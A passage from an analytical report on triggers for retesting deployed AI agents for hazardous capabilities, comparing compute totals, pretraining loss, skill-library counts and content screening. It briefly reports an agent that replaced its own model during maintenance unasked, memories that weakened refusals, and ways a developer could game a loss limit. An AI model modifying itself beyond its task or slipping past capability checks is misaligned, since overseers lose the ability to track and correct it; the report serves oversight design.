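Limiting the inputs is more promising. The plan might allow ten named tools, no access to outside accounts and at most 50 million tokens per task. Testers would then assess the system with all ten tools on and the full token budget. If more tools and tokens never reduce what an agent can do, this one configuration covers all 1,024 combinations of the ten tools, and the operator can switch tools on and off freely. The SkillsBench results show that this assumption can fail, since extra material made some tasks harder. Testers should therefore also try a few smaller combinations, especially those that suit a particular attack.

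This works for settings because the operator controls them and can enforce the limit in software. But a cap on the number of saved skills or weight updates does not determine what the agent learns, and nobody can test skills it has not yet saved. For learning, a plan can only commit the operator to further testing, with a limit set well below the capability threshold to allow for error. CERRE describes a related gap in the AI Act, where a general-purpose system often has no initial conformity assessment to compare a later version against.

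### Changes that the register misses

Small changes can add up. Suppose a rule requires a probe when the token budget doubles, and the operator raises the budget by 50% five times. No single increase triggers a probe, but together they multiply the budget by 7.6. Comparing each new value with the reference state instead of the previous value prevents this. The second increase would then trigger a probe, because it brings the budget to 2.25 times the tested level.

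Cumulative change is easy to measure in a number but harder to measure in a mixture of new prompts, tools and data sources. As a backstop for the AI Act, CERRE suggests checking periodically whether a series of minor updates has become substantial as a whole, though it notes the extra burden. For hazardous capabilities, the same reasoning supports a full assessment on a fixed date.

A change logged for one system can also affect another. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates the risk of surgery, and its vendor improves it under a plan declared in advance. A second uses those estimates to decide how readily to raise an alarm about a patient after surgery. The improvement to the first system may make these alarms less reliable, even though nobody has changed the second. Similarly, an agent that relies on another company's search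 or coding service may gain abilities when that company upgrades the service, but the register kept by the agent's operator would not record the change.

Customers also change a system when they connect the model to their own tools and data, write scaffolding for it or open it to new groups of staff. Under the AI Act, a customer that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one takes on the provider's duties, but CERRE finds no clear obligation to tell the original provider. A provider with many customers may have little means of finding out. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, notes that the Commission set relatively high compute thresholds for modifiers of general-purpose models to become providers, and expects few to do so. Adding tools uses no training compute, so it does not count towards those thresholds.

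The original operator can still log what passes through its own service, such as the token limits it grants and the kinds of tool that customers connect. It can also run the full assessment at the start with strong scaffolding and a wide range of tools, to cover what a capable customer might add later. If anyone can download the model's weights, only the second option remains, because the developer cannot see what happens to the model afterwards.

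A system can also change without a person deciding to change it. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, found that an agent on routine maintenance replaced its own model without being told to. A register that staff fill in would not record this. An automatic check could compare the hash of the running weights with the last approved entry and raise an alarm if they differ. But a hash shows only that the weights have changed, so the operator would still have to find out whether the system had gained an ability.

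## Training compute and number of updates

The training compute (the number of computing operations) used in each update gives a rough measure of how far a model's weights have changed, which a hash does not. Operators can usually calculate it from their training logs without testing the model. More compute has usually meant more ability for models trained from scratch, but the link is much weaker for small updates to a finished model, and a trigger that relies on compute can miss large gains in ability.

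### Adding up the compute

The operator logs the compute used for each update and runs the full assessment when the total since the reference state reaches a set fraction, f, of the compute used to train the original model. If the original training took C₀ operations and the updates took c₁, c₂ and so on, the threshold is reached once c₁ + c₂ + … ≥ f × C₀. The operator resets the total to zero after each assessment.

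By a common approximation, training takes about six operations per weight for every token, and producing text takes about two. Suppose the invented company's agent runs on a model with 100 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The original training then took about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. A weekly update on 2 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²¹, or 0.013% as many. With f set at 1%, the trigger would fire after 75 updates, which is about 17 months. On a five-hour cycle like that of Cursor's Composer model, 75 updates would take 16 days.

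The operator also has to decide which compute to count. Cursor's Composer learns by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a reward strengthens whatever led to the better attempts. Producing the attempts can take a large share of the compute. Composer's attempts come from customers' ordinary sessions, so a log of training jobs alone would omit the compute used to produce them.

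*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes rules for a similar count, meant for limiting how much compute a whole AI company uses to make its models more capable. The rules treat activities that need little compute as negligible. Some of the updates that used the least compute have brought some of the largest gains, so this is a poor assumption for retesting, though it may be reasonable for slowing down a company.

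### Effective compute and the fourfold step

Operation counts understate progress when training methods improve. Effective compute corrects for this by measuring how many operations an older, fixed method would have needed to reach the same performance. If a company doubles its operations and makes its training method twice as efficient, effective compute rises fourfold, and Anthropic's early rule would have required new tests.

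Developers wrote these rules as multiples because of how models improve with scale. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) explains that a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, falls as a power law in compute, so each fourfold increase in compute lowers the loss by the same percentage. With an exponent of 0.05, for example, the reduction is about 7%, whether the run grows from 10²³ operations to 4 × 10²³ or from 10²⁵ to 4 × 10²⁵. A fixed number of added operations would therefore improve a small model far more than a large one.

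Retesting at every fourfold increase in effective compute is a compromise. Over a hundredfold increase, retesting at every doubling, as OpenAI first planned, requires six assessments, while a fourfold rule requires three and a sixfold rule requires two. A fourfold rule is safe only if the last assessment showed that the model would need more than a fourfold increase to reach the capability threshold. Otherwise the model could cross the threshold before the next test.

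Developers designed the fourfold rule for successive large training runs, and it makes little sense for a stream of small updates. To quadruple the hypothetical model's compute, the updates would have to add three times the original amount. That would take 22,500 updates, or more than 400 years at one update a week.

Adjusting for efficiency would bring the date forward, but this is hard to do. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had made training 12.0 times as efficient and better methods 3.7 times as efficient, so an operator who corrected only for methods would miss most of the gain. The gain can also depend on the size of the run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives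 a hypothetical example of a technique that improves efficiency by 1.1× at 10²⁰ operations and 4× at 10²⁵. An operator who measured it in a small trial would badly underestimate its effect on a large run.

A more basic problem is that operators can find the efficiency factor only by measuring how well the model performs. An operator who has calculated effective compute properly has therefore already run a probe, and might as well use its score directly.

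### The European one-third rule

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model, with a provider's duties, if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission treats a modification that large as a sign that the model's capabilities, generality or risks have changed significantly.

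For the invented model, a third of the original training compute is 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 2,500 updates. A company that updates weekly would reach that total in 48 years, and one that updates every five hours would reach it in 17 months. Both figures assume that someone adds up the compute from all the updates. A company that treated each update as a separate modification would never reach the threshold, because each one uses only 0.013% of the original compute, far below 33%.

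How strict a one-third limit is depends on the kind of training. If a company continued the original training on more general text, a third more compute would lower the loss by only about 1.4% at the exponent used above. The rule would then be quite sensitive, because that is a much smaller step than a fourfold increase. But few companies modify a model that way. Most train it on a narrow set of tasks, which takes far less compute.

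### Large gains from little training

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews ways of improving a model after its main training. It compares them by compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute an unimproved model would need to match the improved model's benchmark score.

Toolformer, for example, is a model with 6.7 billion weights that was fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, an OpenAI model that had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, on benchmarks of facts, maths and dates. The gain on those benchmarks was therefore more than 20, and the fine-tuning took only about 0.1% as much compute as the original training.

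| Improvement | Equivalent increase in training compute | Fine-tuning cost, as a share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Using a calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | Over 20× on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% |
| Browsing the web (WebGPT) | Over 13× on question answering | About 0.01% |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a second model | Over 26× on maths | About 0.05% |
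| Asking the model to think step by step | Over 9× on many benchmarks | None |
| Training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900× at following instructions, none on many language benchmarks | About 0.31% |

Most of the improvements studied had a gain above 5, but fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, so a compute trigger would barely register it. Toolformer's fine-tuning adds 0.001 × C₀ to the log, while matching its scores by ordinary training would have added at least 19 × C₀. The log therefore understates the change by a factor of about 19,000. A company could also apply the same technique to someone else's model and use less than 1/300 of the European compute limit.

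These figures come from other researchers' published results, and Davidson and colleagues did not have high confidence in the individual estimates. The gains are also mostly narrow. Learning to use a calculator makes a model better at sums, whereas training with 20 times the compute makes it better at almost everything. The survey covers models from 2023 and earlier, and developers now apply many of these techniques before release, so an operator can't get the same gains by applying them again. Still, none of the later evidence shows that compute is a good measure of what a small update does.

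In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on a single problem. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average over six maths benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave the same 73.6% on MATH500. Almost every problem they tried alone raised the MATH500 score by about 30 points or more.

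Training on one example can still involve many attempts. The model made 1,024 attempts at the problem at each step, so a run of 2,000 steps took about 2 million attempts, or 6.3 billion tokens if every answer was as long as the set-up allowed. For a model originally trained on a trillion tokens, this would be roughly 1% of the original compute at most. A trigger that counted examples would have recorded only one, and a trigger set at a third of the original compute would not have fired either.

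In the same experiments, gains within a single run were not proportional to compute. In the run with 1,209 training problems, test scores rose for about 1,000 steps and then barely improved over the next 1,000. In one of the runs with a single training problem, the average score rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000, long after the model had learned to answer that problem correctly almost every time.

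### Old abilities and new ones

Wang and colleagues took the result as support for the view that the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) could already reason well, not as evidence that it had learned mathematics from one problem. One of the problems that worked was an easy piece of algebra about wind pressure on a sail. The base model answered 12.7 in 57.8% of its attempts, which is closer to the truth than the official answer of 12.8. Part of the improvement came from learning to put answers in the format that the test expected. Rewarding the model only for varied output, without checking whether it was right, raised the MATH500 score by about 27 points.

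This looks much more like elicitation than learning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) supports that reading using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Models trained by reinforcement learning solve more problems than their base models on a single attempt, but fewer when k is large. The base models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning, and training made the good ones more common.

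Both results can hold. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it solves it at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A base model with p = 2% looks incapable on one attempt but has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100. Training that raises p to 50% can look like it added a new ability, even though the base model could already solve the problem.

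Training can also add a new ability. The same study found that distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's answers, did add reasoning that the base model lacked. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) presents the opposing view on reinforcement learning, that it can take a model beyond its base when the tasks follow a curriculum, or graded sequence. Products that learn from their users may be closer to distillation than to the single-problem experiment. When a security researcher corrects a coding agent's failed exploit, the correction may contain something the model could not have found in any number of attempts.

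An update can bring out an ability the system already had or add a new one, and both kinds of gain matter for a capability threshold. If the ability already existed, the last full assessment was too low even when it was written, because better elicitation would have revealed the ability then. If the ability is new, even a perfect assessment is now out of date.

An elicited gain can be dangerous too. Raising the success rate from 2% to 50% cuts the average number of attempts per success from 50 to 2. This matters much more when each failure takes a month in a laboratory or alerts the defenders than when an attacker can easily check each attempt, for example by running an exploit against a private copy of the target.

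An operator can partly distinguish new abilities from existing ones by retesting the reference state. Whenever the updated model solves a probe item that the old version failed, testers give the old version several hundred more attempts. A success shows that the ability was already there. If the old version fails 300 times in a row, its chance of success per attempt is probably below 1% (the 95% upper limit is about 3/300). The ability may then be new, though a better prompt might still have brought it out in the old version.

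### Updates, examples, operations and distance

Besides compute, an operator could count the updates themselves, count the examples in them, or measure how far the weights have moved.

| Quantity | Cost to measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of updates | Almost none | Depends on how the operator divides up the training |
| Number of examples | Almost none | One problem can do as much as 1,209 |
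| Training compute | Some bookkeeping | Ignores what the training was for |
| Distance moved in weight space | Storage for the old weights and a simple calculation | Ignores the direction of the change |

The number of updates is the least informative measure of how much a model has learned. Cursor's Tab model, which has a shorter update cycle, could go through 4,400 to 5,800 updates a year, against about 1,750 for Composer. The difference reflects how quickly Cursor can collect data and release a new version. An operator could also halve the count by combining updates in pairs, without changing what the model learns. Composer's measured gains from an update were small, while training on one problem doubled a model's maths score. These results suggest that a given number of updates does not correspond to a fixed gain in ability.

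Distance in weight space measures how far the model's live weights are from its reference weights. The operator calculates it as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two sets. Unlike the update count and the compute total, distance reflects whether successive updates build on each other. A hundred equal steps in one direction move the weights 100 steps away, while a hundred equal steps in unrelated directions move them only about 10 (the square root of 100). If the operator reverses an update, the distance falls again, but the update count and the compute total don't.

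How much a small update changes a test score depends on how far it moves the weights in the direction that raises that score most steeply. In a model with 100 billion weights, a random update typically moves them only about 1/300,000 as far in that direction as an update of the same length pointed straight along it. Real updates aren't random, but their direction depends on the reward rather than the test score. If the reward is for edits that users keep, the model could get much better at attacking networks after a small change in its weights, or no better after a large one.

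Another weakness of the three running totals is that they grow at a constant rate when updates come at a steady pace and size, so the trigger works like a fixed schedule. For the invented company, setting f at 0.34% would mean a full assessment every 26 weeks. The compute total improves on a fixed schedule only when the rate of training changes. If the company tripled the number of tokens per update, the trigger would fire every nine weeks without anyone revising the schedule.

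### Pretraining loss as a yardstick

In November and December 2026, leading AI companies argued in public about what to measure instead of compute. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers measure the loss on text the model has not seen. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale. Pachocki suggested "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models.

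Pachocki also published OpenAI's measurements of loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on unseen material from the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, posted on December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit, and the most important for retesting is that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, gives the numbers.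 The capability score comes from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one figure.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measured loss on different text, so losses can be compared only between models from the same company. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o at almost the same loss, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A loss limit set between 0.876 and 0.902 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model.

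The two measures have also sped up at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the public version of the index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024. OpenAI's loss barely moved in that period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training. The loss began to fall quickly in 2026, but 机器之心 reports from METR's analysis that the capability index did not speed up as much.

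Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make its model's loss look worse while giving up almost nothing, for example by changing the last phase of pretraining, since customers don't pay for a low loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give a crude example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They still support a limit as part of a wider set of limits, and think an outside party could spot the worst abuses. Kaplan's third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which might be harder to align.

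Differences in how models split text into tokens also complicate comparisons between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token. An operator comparing versions of one model would avoid this problem if it split text the same way and used the same test material each time.

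Pretraining loss is of little use as a trigger for retesting a deployed product. If the operator updates the model by reinforcement learning, as Cursor does, the base model and its loss stay the same. The loss would change if the operator continued pretraining on new text or replaced the base model, but a change register already triggers a full assessment when the base model changes.

### The 10²⁶ line

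On the same day as Kaplan's post, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, some far fewer. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that these include models that advanced the frontier. McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). A reply to that post notes that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, because McCandlish said only "most".

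California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, so a developer could release a very capable model, and later modify it substantially, without the model ever meeting the law's definition of a frontier model. McCandlish thinks regulators should also consider what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. Anthropic has recommended a lower threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers since June. Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶, because better methods now account for most of the gains. Developers still need compute for the experiments that produce those methods, but the finished model's total does not include it.

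### Setting a compute trigger

Compute still has some practical advantages. An operator can estimate it before an update begins and can test the result of a large retraining run before release, as with other planned changes. An auditor can check the total against hardware records, and the model cannot influence it, just as it cannot influence a fixed date.

Evidence that some gains take little compute suggests separating routine updates from new kinds of training. An operator could let the total build up while it repeats the same method on the same kind of data. It would record any new training method, reward or source of data in the change register and run a probe at once, however little compute the change used. Under this rule, the first run of reinforcement learning on a single maths problem and the first week of training on security researchers' sessions would both require a probe.

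The operator has to set the fraction f from its own record. After each full assessment, it can compare the change in score with the compute added since the previous one. If adding 0.3% of the original compute has never moved the cyberattack score by more than a fifth of the remaining distance to the threshold, testing at every 0.3% leaves a fair margin. But at two assessments a year, collecting even ten comparisons would take several years, and each change of method makes the earlier ones less relevant.

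A compute total also stays at zero while an agent writes new procedures into its skill library, since saving text takes no training.

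## Growth of memory stores and skill libraries

Counting the entries in a memory store or skill library is easy, so a rule such as "retest after every 200 new skills" is simple to write and audit. But the count is a poor measure of what the agent can do, because the agent may never retrieve most of the entries it saves, and one entry can affect its abilities more than hundreds of others.

### How an agent saves and reuses a skill

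Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Memento-Skills*, describe a system that learns by writing and rewriting its own skills. It runs on a fixed model, Gemini 3.1 Flash, and starts with five simple skills, such as searching the web. Each skill is a folder of instructions and code. For every task, the system goes through the same cycle:

1. It receives the task, along with general tips that it saved after earlier failures.
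2. A router, a small model trained for the purpose, looks for the skill most likely to help. If nothing fits, the system can write a new skill on the spot.
3. The main model carries out the task with the help of the skill.
4. A judge, another language model, compares the result with the correct answer.
5. The system updates the skill's success rate. After a failure it also saves a tip, identifies the skill most responsible and rewrites it. If a skill keeps failing, the system creates a new one.

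The system can also run a small test on each rewritten skill and restore the old version if the new one fails. Like Cursor's check before each release, this test catches a skill that has got worse but not one that has become dangerous.

Zhou and colleagues let the system practise on two sets of questions and then tested it on new ones. For comparison, they ran a version that went through the same cycle but never improved or added skills.

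| Question set | Practice questions | Skills, before and after | Score on new questions | Score without skill improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (research tasks that need browsing and other tools) | 100 | 5 → 41 | 66.0% | 52.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard academic questions) | 788 | 5 → 235 | 38.7% | 17.9% |

The gain was 13.7 points on GAIA with 36 new skills and 20.8 points on the exam with 230, or about 0.38 and 0.09 points per skill. An operator who had seen only the GAIA result and assumed the same gain per skill would have expected 230 skills to add 88 points on the exam, which is more than the score could have risen.

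The count also misses changes to existing skills. Because the system rewrites skills in place, a library could stay at 41 entries for months while every one of them improved. Improved skills may also go unused. On GAIA, the system never used most of its improved skills in the test, because no test question was similar enough to the ones it had practised on.

The agents in these experiments practiced on questions with known answers. A deployed agent usually learns from weaker signals, such as a user complaint or a program crash, so it may gain less from each task.

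### Why 100 skills can add a lot or almost nothing

*Resource2Skill* (Fan, Di and colleagues, 2026) measured how an agent's performance changes with the size of its skill library. The library's skills are extracted from tutorial videos, code, articles and finished files for seven kinds of work, including spreadsheets, web pages and 3D scenes. The same agent attempted the same 80 tasks for each kind of work with larger and larger parts of the library, and an AI judge scored the results.

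Scores rose with library size in every field but levelled off near 200 skills. The first 200 skills added between 3.1 and 14.2 points, depending on the field, while growing from 400 skills to the full library added at most 0.8. An operator might therefore retest each time the library doubles, as with token budgets, for example at 50, 100, 200 and 400 skills. Tests would then become less frequent as the library grows.

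Another experiment in the same paper shows how that rule could fail. Fan and colleagues started with a pool of 891 skills and let the system find up to 100 more online when the pool was inadequate. The average score rose from 65.4% to 66.1% on the standard tasks and from 41.2% to 62.8% on a set of novel tasks, though the pool had grown by only about 11%, far short of a doubling.

The researchers chose the novel tasks because the existing pool didn't cover them, so 21.6 points is the gain from filling a known gap, not the gain that 100 new skills would usually bring. Such gaps matter most for retesting, because an agent that stayed below a threshold in its last full assessment did so by failing some hazardous tasks. A skill that fills one of those gaps could have an effect closer to the second result than the first.

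An average over many skills can hide a large effect from one of them. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) compared coding agents with and without skills and found that skills raised the share of requirements met only slightly, from 76.59% to 76.93%. One skill, for configuring a software library, raised it from 59.61% to 77.30% on the tasks it was meant for, about 50 times the average gain.

An agent's performance also depends on how it picks skills from its library. In a smaller comparison by Fan and colleagues, the agent averaged 57.3% without skills, 58.0% with skills picked at random, and 68.9% with the best selection method. The library was the same size in each case, so a rule based on size could not have distinguished the 0.7-point gain from the 11.6-point gain.

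### When a larger library makes an agent worse

Adding skills can also lower performance, because the agent has more to choose from. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, Li (2026) tested two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on artificial libraries of 5 to 200 skills. Each task called for exactly one skill. The models chose correctly more than 90% of the time with 20 skills, but about 20% of the time with 200.

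Li fitted the results with the formula

accuracy ≈ α / (1 + (N/κ)^γ)

where N is the number of skills, α is the accuracy in a small library, κ is the size at which accuracy falls to half of α, and γ sets how steep the fall is. The fitted κ was about 92 for GPT-4o-mini and 84 for GPT-4o. Multiplying the accuracy by N gives the number of skills that the model would find when a task called for them. For GPT-4o-mini, this peaks at about 45, in a library of somewhat more than 100. Beyond that point, each added skill costs the model more of its old skills than it gains.

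Similarity between skills caused much of the drop in accuracy. With 20 clearly different skills, both models always chose the right one. When Li kept the library at 20 skills but replaced half of them with near-duplicates of the other half, accuracy fell by 18 to 30 percentage points.

More recent models degrade less abruptly. Chen, Yu and colleagues tested 15 models with 1,141 real skills in *The Scaling Laws of Skills in LLM Agent Systems* and found that accuracy falls with the logarithm of library size, so each doubling of the library lowers it by about the same number of points. In *SkillCoach* (2026), even with 50,000 irrelevant skills in the library, GPT-5.5 picked at least one of the right skills in 40% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 60%.

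These experiments measure the choice of skill, but wrong choices can also lower success on whole tasks. In *More Skills, Worse Agents?*, Song and Wei (2026) expanded small sets of helpful skills into a library of 202, and the pass rate fell by 21 percentage points. In *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, a review of how researchers test skills, Zhang (2026) warns against treating this fall as the typical effect of growth. Song and Wei used only 38 pairings of a task with one of two models, and they chose these because every original skill had raised the pass rate by at least 4 points. If they chose the pairings and measured the fall on the same runs, some of the original gains were luck, and part of the fall would have happened without a larger library.

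The mix of sound and faulty entries also matters. *SkillOps* (2026) kept the ratio of sound to faulty skills constant while the library grew from 200 to 2,000 skills, and most methods' success rates barely changed. Agents that write their own skills may not keep that ratio constant. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) found in *Library Drift* that when nobody prunes a library based on results, it becomes harder to search and the agent stops improving.

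### Skills that an agent has but does not open

An agent can perform worse without having lost the ability. Many agents at first see only the names and short descriptions of their skills, and open a skill's full text if it looks relevant. In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) gave three open-weight models 82 tasks with the right skills installed, then added as many as 1,000 irrelevant skills.

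| | No irrelevant skills | 1,000 irrelevant skills |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the needed skills that the agent opened | 73.6% | 27.4% |
| Runs in which it opened no skill | 9.3% | 51.6% |
| Tasks solved at least once in three attempts | 51.6% | 38.6% |

Task success fell less than skill use because the models could sometimes solve a task without a skill. The agents mostly opened too few skills and seldom opened the wrong ones. *Skill-Use* (2026) found the same pattern in libraries of only 10 to 30 skills.

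The models could still recognise the right skills. When Liu and colleagues asked them to choose from the full list without doing the task, they picked 73.9% of the needed skills. The researchers then added a step that selects up to five skills before the agent starts work. With 1,000 irrelevant skills installed, this raised one model's success rate from 42.7% to 58.5%.

A large library can hold abilities that the agent rarely shows, and a better search method can bring them out all at once, even if no entries are added. The operator should record any new search method in the change register and run a probe. In a full assessment, testers should also give the agent the relevant skills directly. Otherwise, they may mistake a poor search for a lack of ability.

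### Evidence from cyberattack tests

Most of these studies use harmless tasks, and their results may not carry over to hazardous ones. *When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 180 runs of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent attempted 15 hacking exercises three times with each of four amounts of written guidance. It succeeded in 35 of 45 runs (77.8%) with almost no guidance and in 39 of 45 (86.7%) with the most.

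The guidance grew 61-fold, from 591 tokens to 36,001, so a trigger based on the amount of stored text could have fired several times. The 8.9-point difference could easily be due to chance, but the 95% confidence interval, from a loss of 6.8 points to a gain of 24.6, doesn't rule out a large benefit. The agent also had little room to improve, as Chacko and colleagues acknowledge. An operator needs to know whether skills help with tasks the agent still fails, which is hard to learn from exercises it already solves four times out of five. By contrast, gains have been reported for CyberEvolver, another system for cyber tasks.

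Chacko and colleagues suggest that skills added little because the agent's tools gave it fast and exact feedback. An agent that learns within seconds that a step has failed can correct itself without written advice. They cite an earlier version of *SkillsBench* (2026), in which skills added 4.5 points in software engineering but 51.9 in healthcare. The explanation is a hypothesis, and the two fields differ in many ways besides feedback.

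If the hypothesis is right, retesting triggers should give saved procedures more weight for biology, where a laboratory result can take weeks, than for cyberattacks.

### Harmless memories and safety behaviour

Memory can also change an agent's propensities. An April 2026 study found that memories of harmless tasks weakened safety behaviour and the effect appeared early and lasted. One possible reason is that a store full of completed requests gives the agent many examples of compliance and few of refusal.

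A trigger set at 200 entries would have fired too late to catch this change. Screening entries for dangerous content would also have missed it, because each entry was harmless on its own.

An operator can test separately whether stored memories change what an agent refuses. After every few new entries, the operator runs a fixed set of requests that the agent should refuse, once with the live memory store and once with an empty one. The weights are the same in both runs, so a difference larger than chance would explain must come from the memory. The operator can then delete or replace entries until the agent refuses as it should.

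### Screening what each entry contains

To detect changes in capabilities, an operator can screen what the agent saves instead of measuring how much it saves. The screen has to cover rewritten entries as well as new ones. The operator can detect rewritten entries by storing a hash of each entry and checking for changes.

To sort entries by subject, a language model reads each one and labels it as relevant to cyberattacks, biology, AI research or none of these. Skills in Fan and colleagues' library averaged about 3,200 to 5,700 tokens, depending on the field. At 20 skills a week and an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, reading all of them would cost about $22 a year. The labels can miss skills that transfer between fields. For example, a general method for planning long tasks might help an agent attack a network even though its text never mentions security.

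**Distance from existing entries.** An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The operator can score a new entry's novelty as 1 minus its highest cosine similarity (a standard measure of how alike two lists are) to any entry in the reference library. A near-copy scores close to 0, and an entry unlike any in the library scores much higher. As with token budgets, the reference library has to be the last fully assessed version, because small changes could otherwise add up unnoticed.

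Distance is only a rough guide to usefulness. A high novelty score is a reason to test an entry, but a low score is not enough reason to skip testing, because a one-line change can make a broken procedure work while barely altering its score. Texts that look relevant are not always the most helpful, either. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) compared five candidate skills for each of 23 tasks under three set-ups. In 16 of the 69 comparisons, the skill that looked most relevant did worse than at least one ranked below it.

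A note that a customer prefers short emails needs less scrutiny than instructions for a ten-step task. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the skill gave the agent a steady procedure to follow in 65.7% of cases and supplied missing facts in only 4.5%.

Screening should cover entries without code as well as those with it. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, written descriptions alone raised the average score from 57.3% to 65.0%, and adding images and code raised it to 68.9%, so the text accounted for about two-thirds of the total gain. Some plain facts also need screening, such as a saved password that lets the agent into another system.

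**Retrievals.** The operator logs each time the agent opens or saves an entry. A skill the agent opens in 300 sessions a week affects far more of its work than 300 skills it never opens. But the operator should not wait for a retrieval before testing a worrying entry, because a user could ask for that skill by name the next day. The log is more useful for deciding which entries to test first and for noticing when an old entry comes into use.

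Testers cannot tell from retrieval logs whether a skill helped. Zhang points out that sessions in which an agent opens a skill may have harder or easier tasks than other sessions, so comparing success rates between the two groups is misleading. Testers need to run the same probe items with and without the skill, several times each.

Testers should also compare total scores, not individual items. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each item, with or without the new skill, and testers run each item three times with the skill and three times without it. Zhang calculates that about 34% of items will seem to get worse by chance alone. By the same arithmetic, another 34% will seem to improve. In a probe of 50 items, each group would contain about 17.

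Researchers have measured several of the effects behind this scheme on ordinary tasks: how often agents open their skills, how near-duplicates affect which skill they choose, and how much text and code contribute. Using such measurements to decide when to retest for hazardous abilities is a proposal. An operator could test it by taking entries known to raise a score on a restricted test, mixing them with several hundred ordinary ones, and counting how many of the planted entries the screen catches and how many harmless ones it flags.

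### One entry against 200

Suppose the invented company with the coding and IT agent runs a full assessment at the end of week 19 and decides to repeat it after every 200 new skills. By the end of week 29, the agent has saved 200 new skills for tasks such as setting up printers and processing invoices. The company spends $200,000 on another assessment and finds that nothing relevant has changed.

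In week 30, while helping a customer test its defences, the agent saves a procedure for tracking what it has already tried. Before this, it could carry out each stage of a long attack but lost track of its progress between stages. The procedure fixes this and takes the agent over the threshold for cyberattack ability. The count has only just restarted, so the next assessment comes at the end of week 39, more than nine weeks after the agent crosses the threshold. At 20 skills a week, the rule costs $1.04 million a year.

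With a content-based screen, the company flags the week-30 entry on the day the agent saves it, because it is a procedure, it concerns security and it is unlike anything in the reference library. Testers run the 50-item security probe four times without the entry and four times with it loaded:

| Library | Successes in 200 attempts |
|---|---|
| Reference library from week 19 | 60 |
| With the 200 routine procedures added | 62 |
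| With the week-30 entry added as well | 96 |

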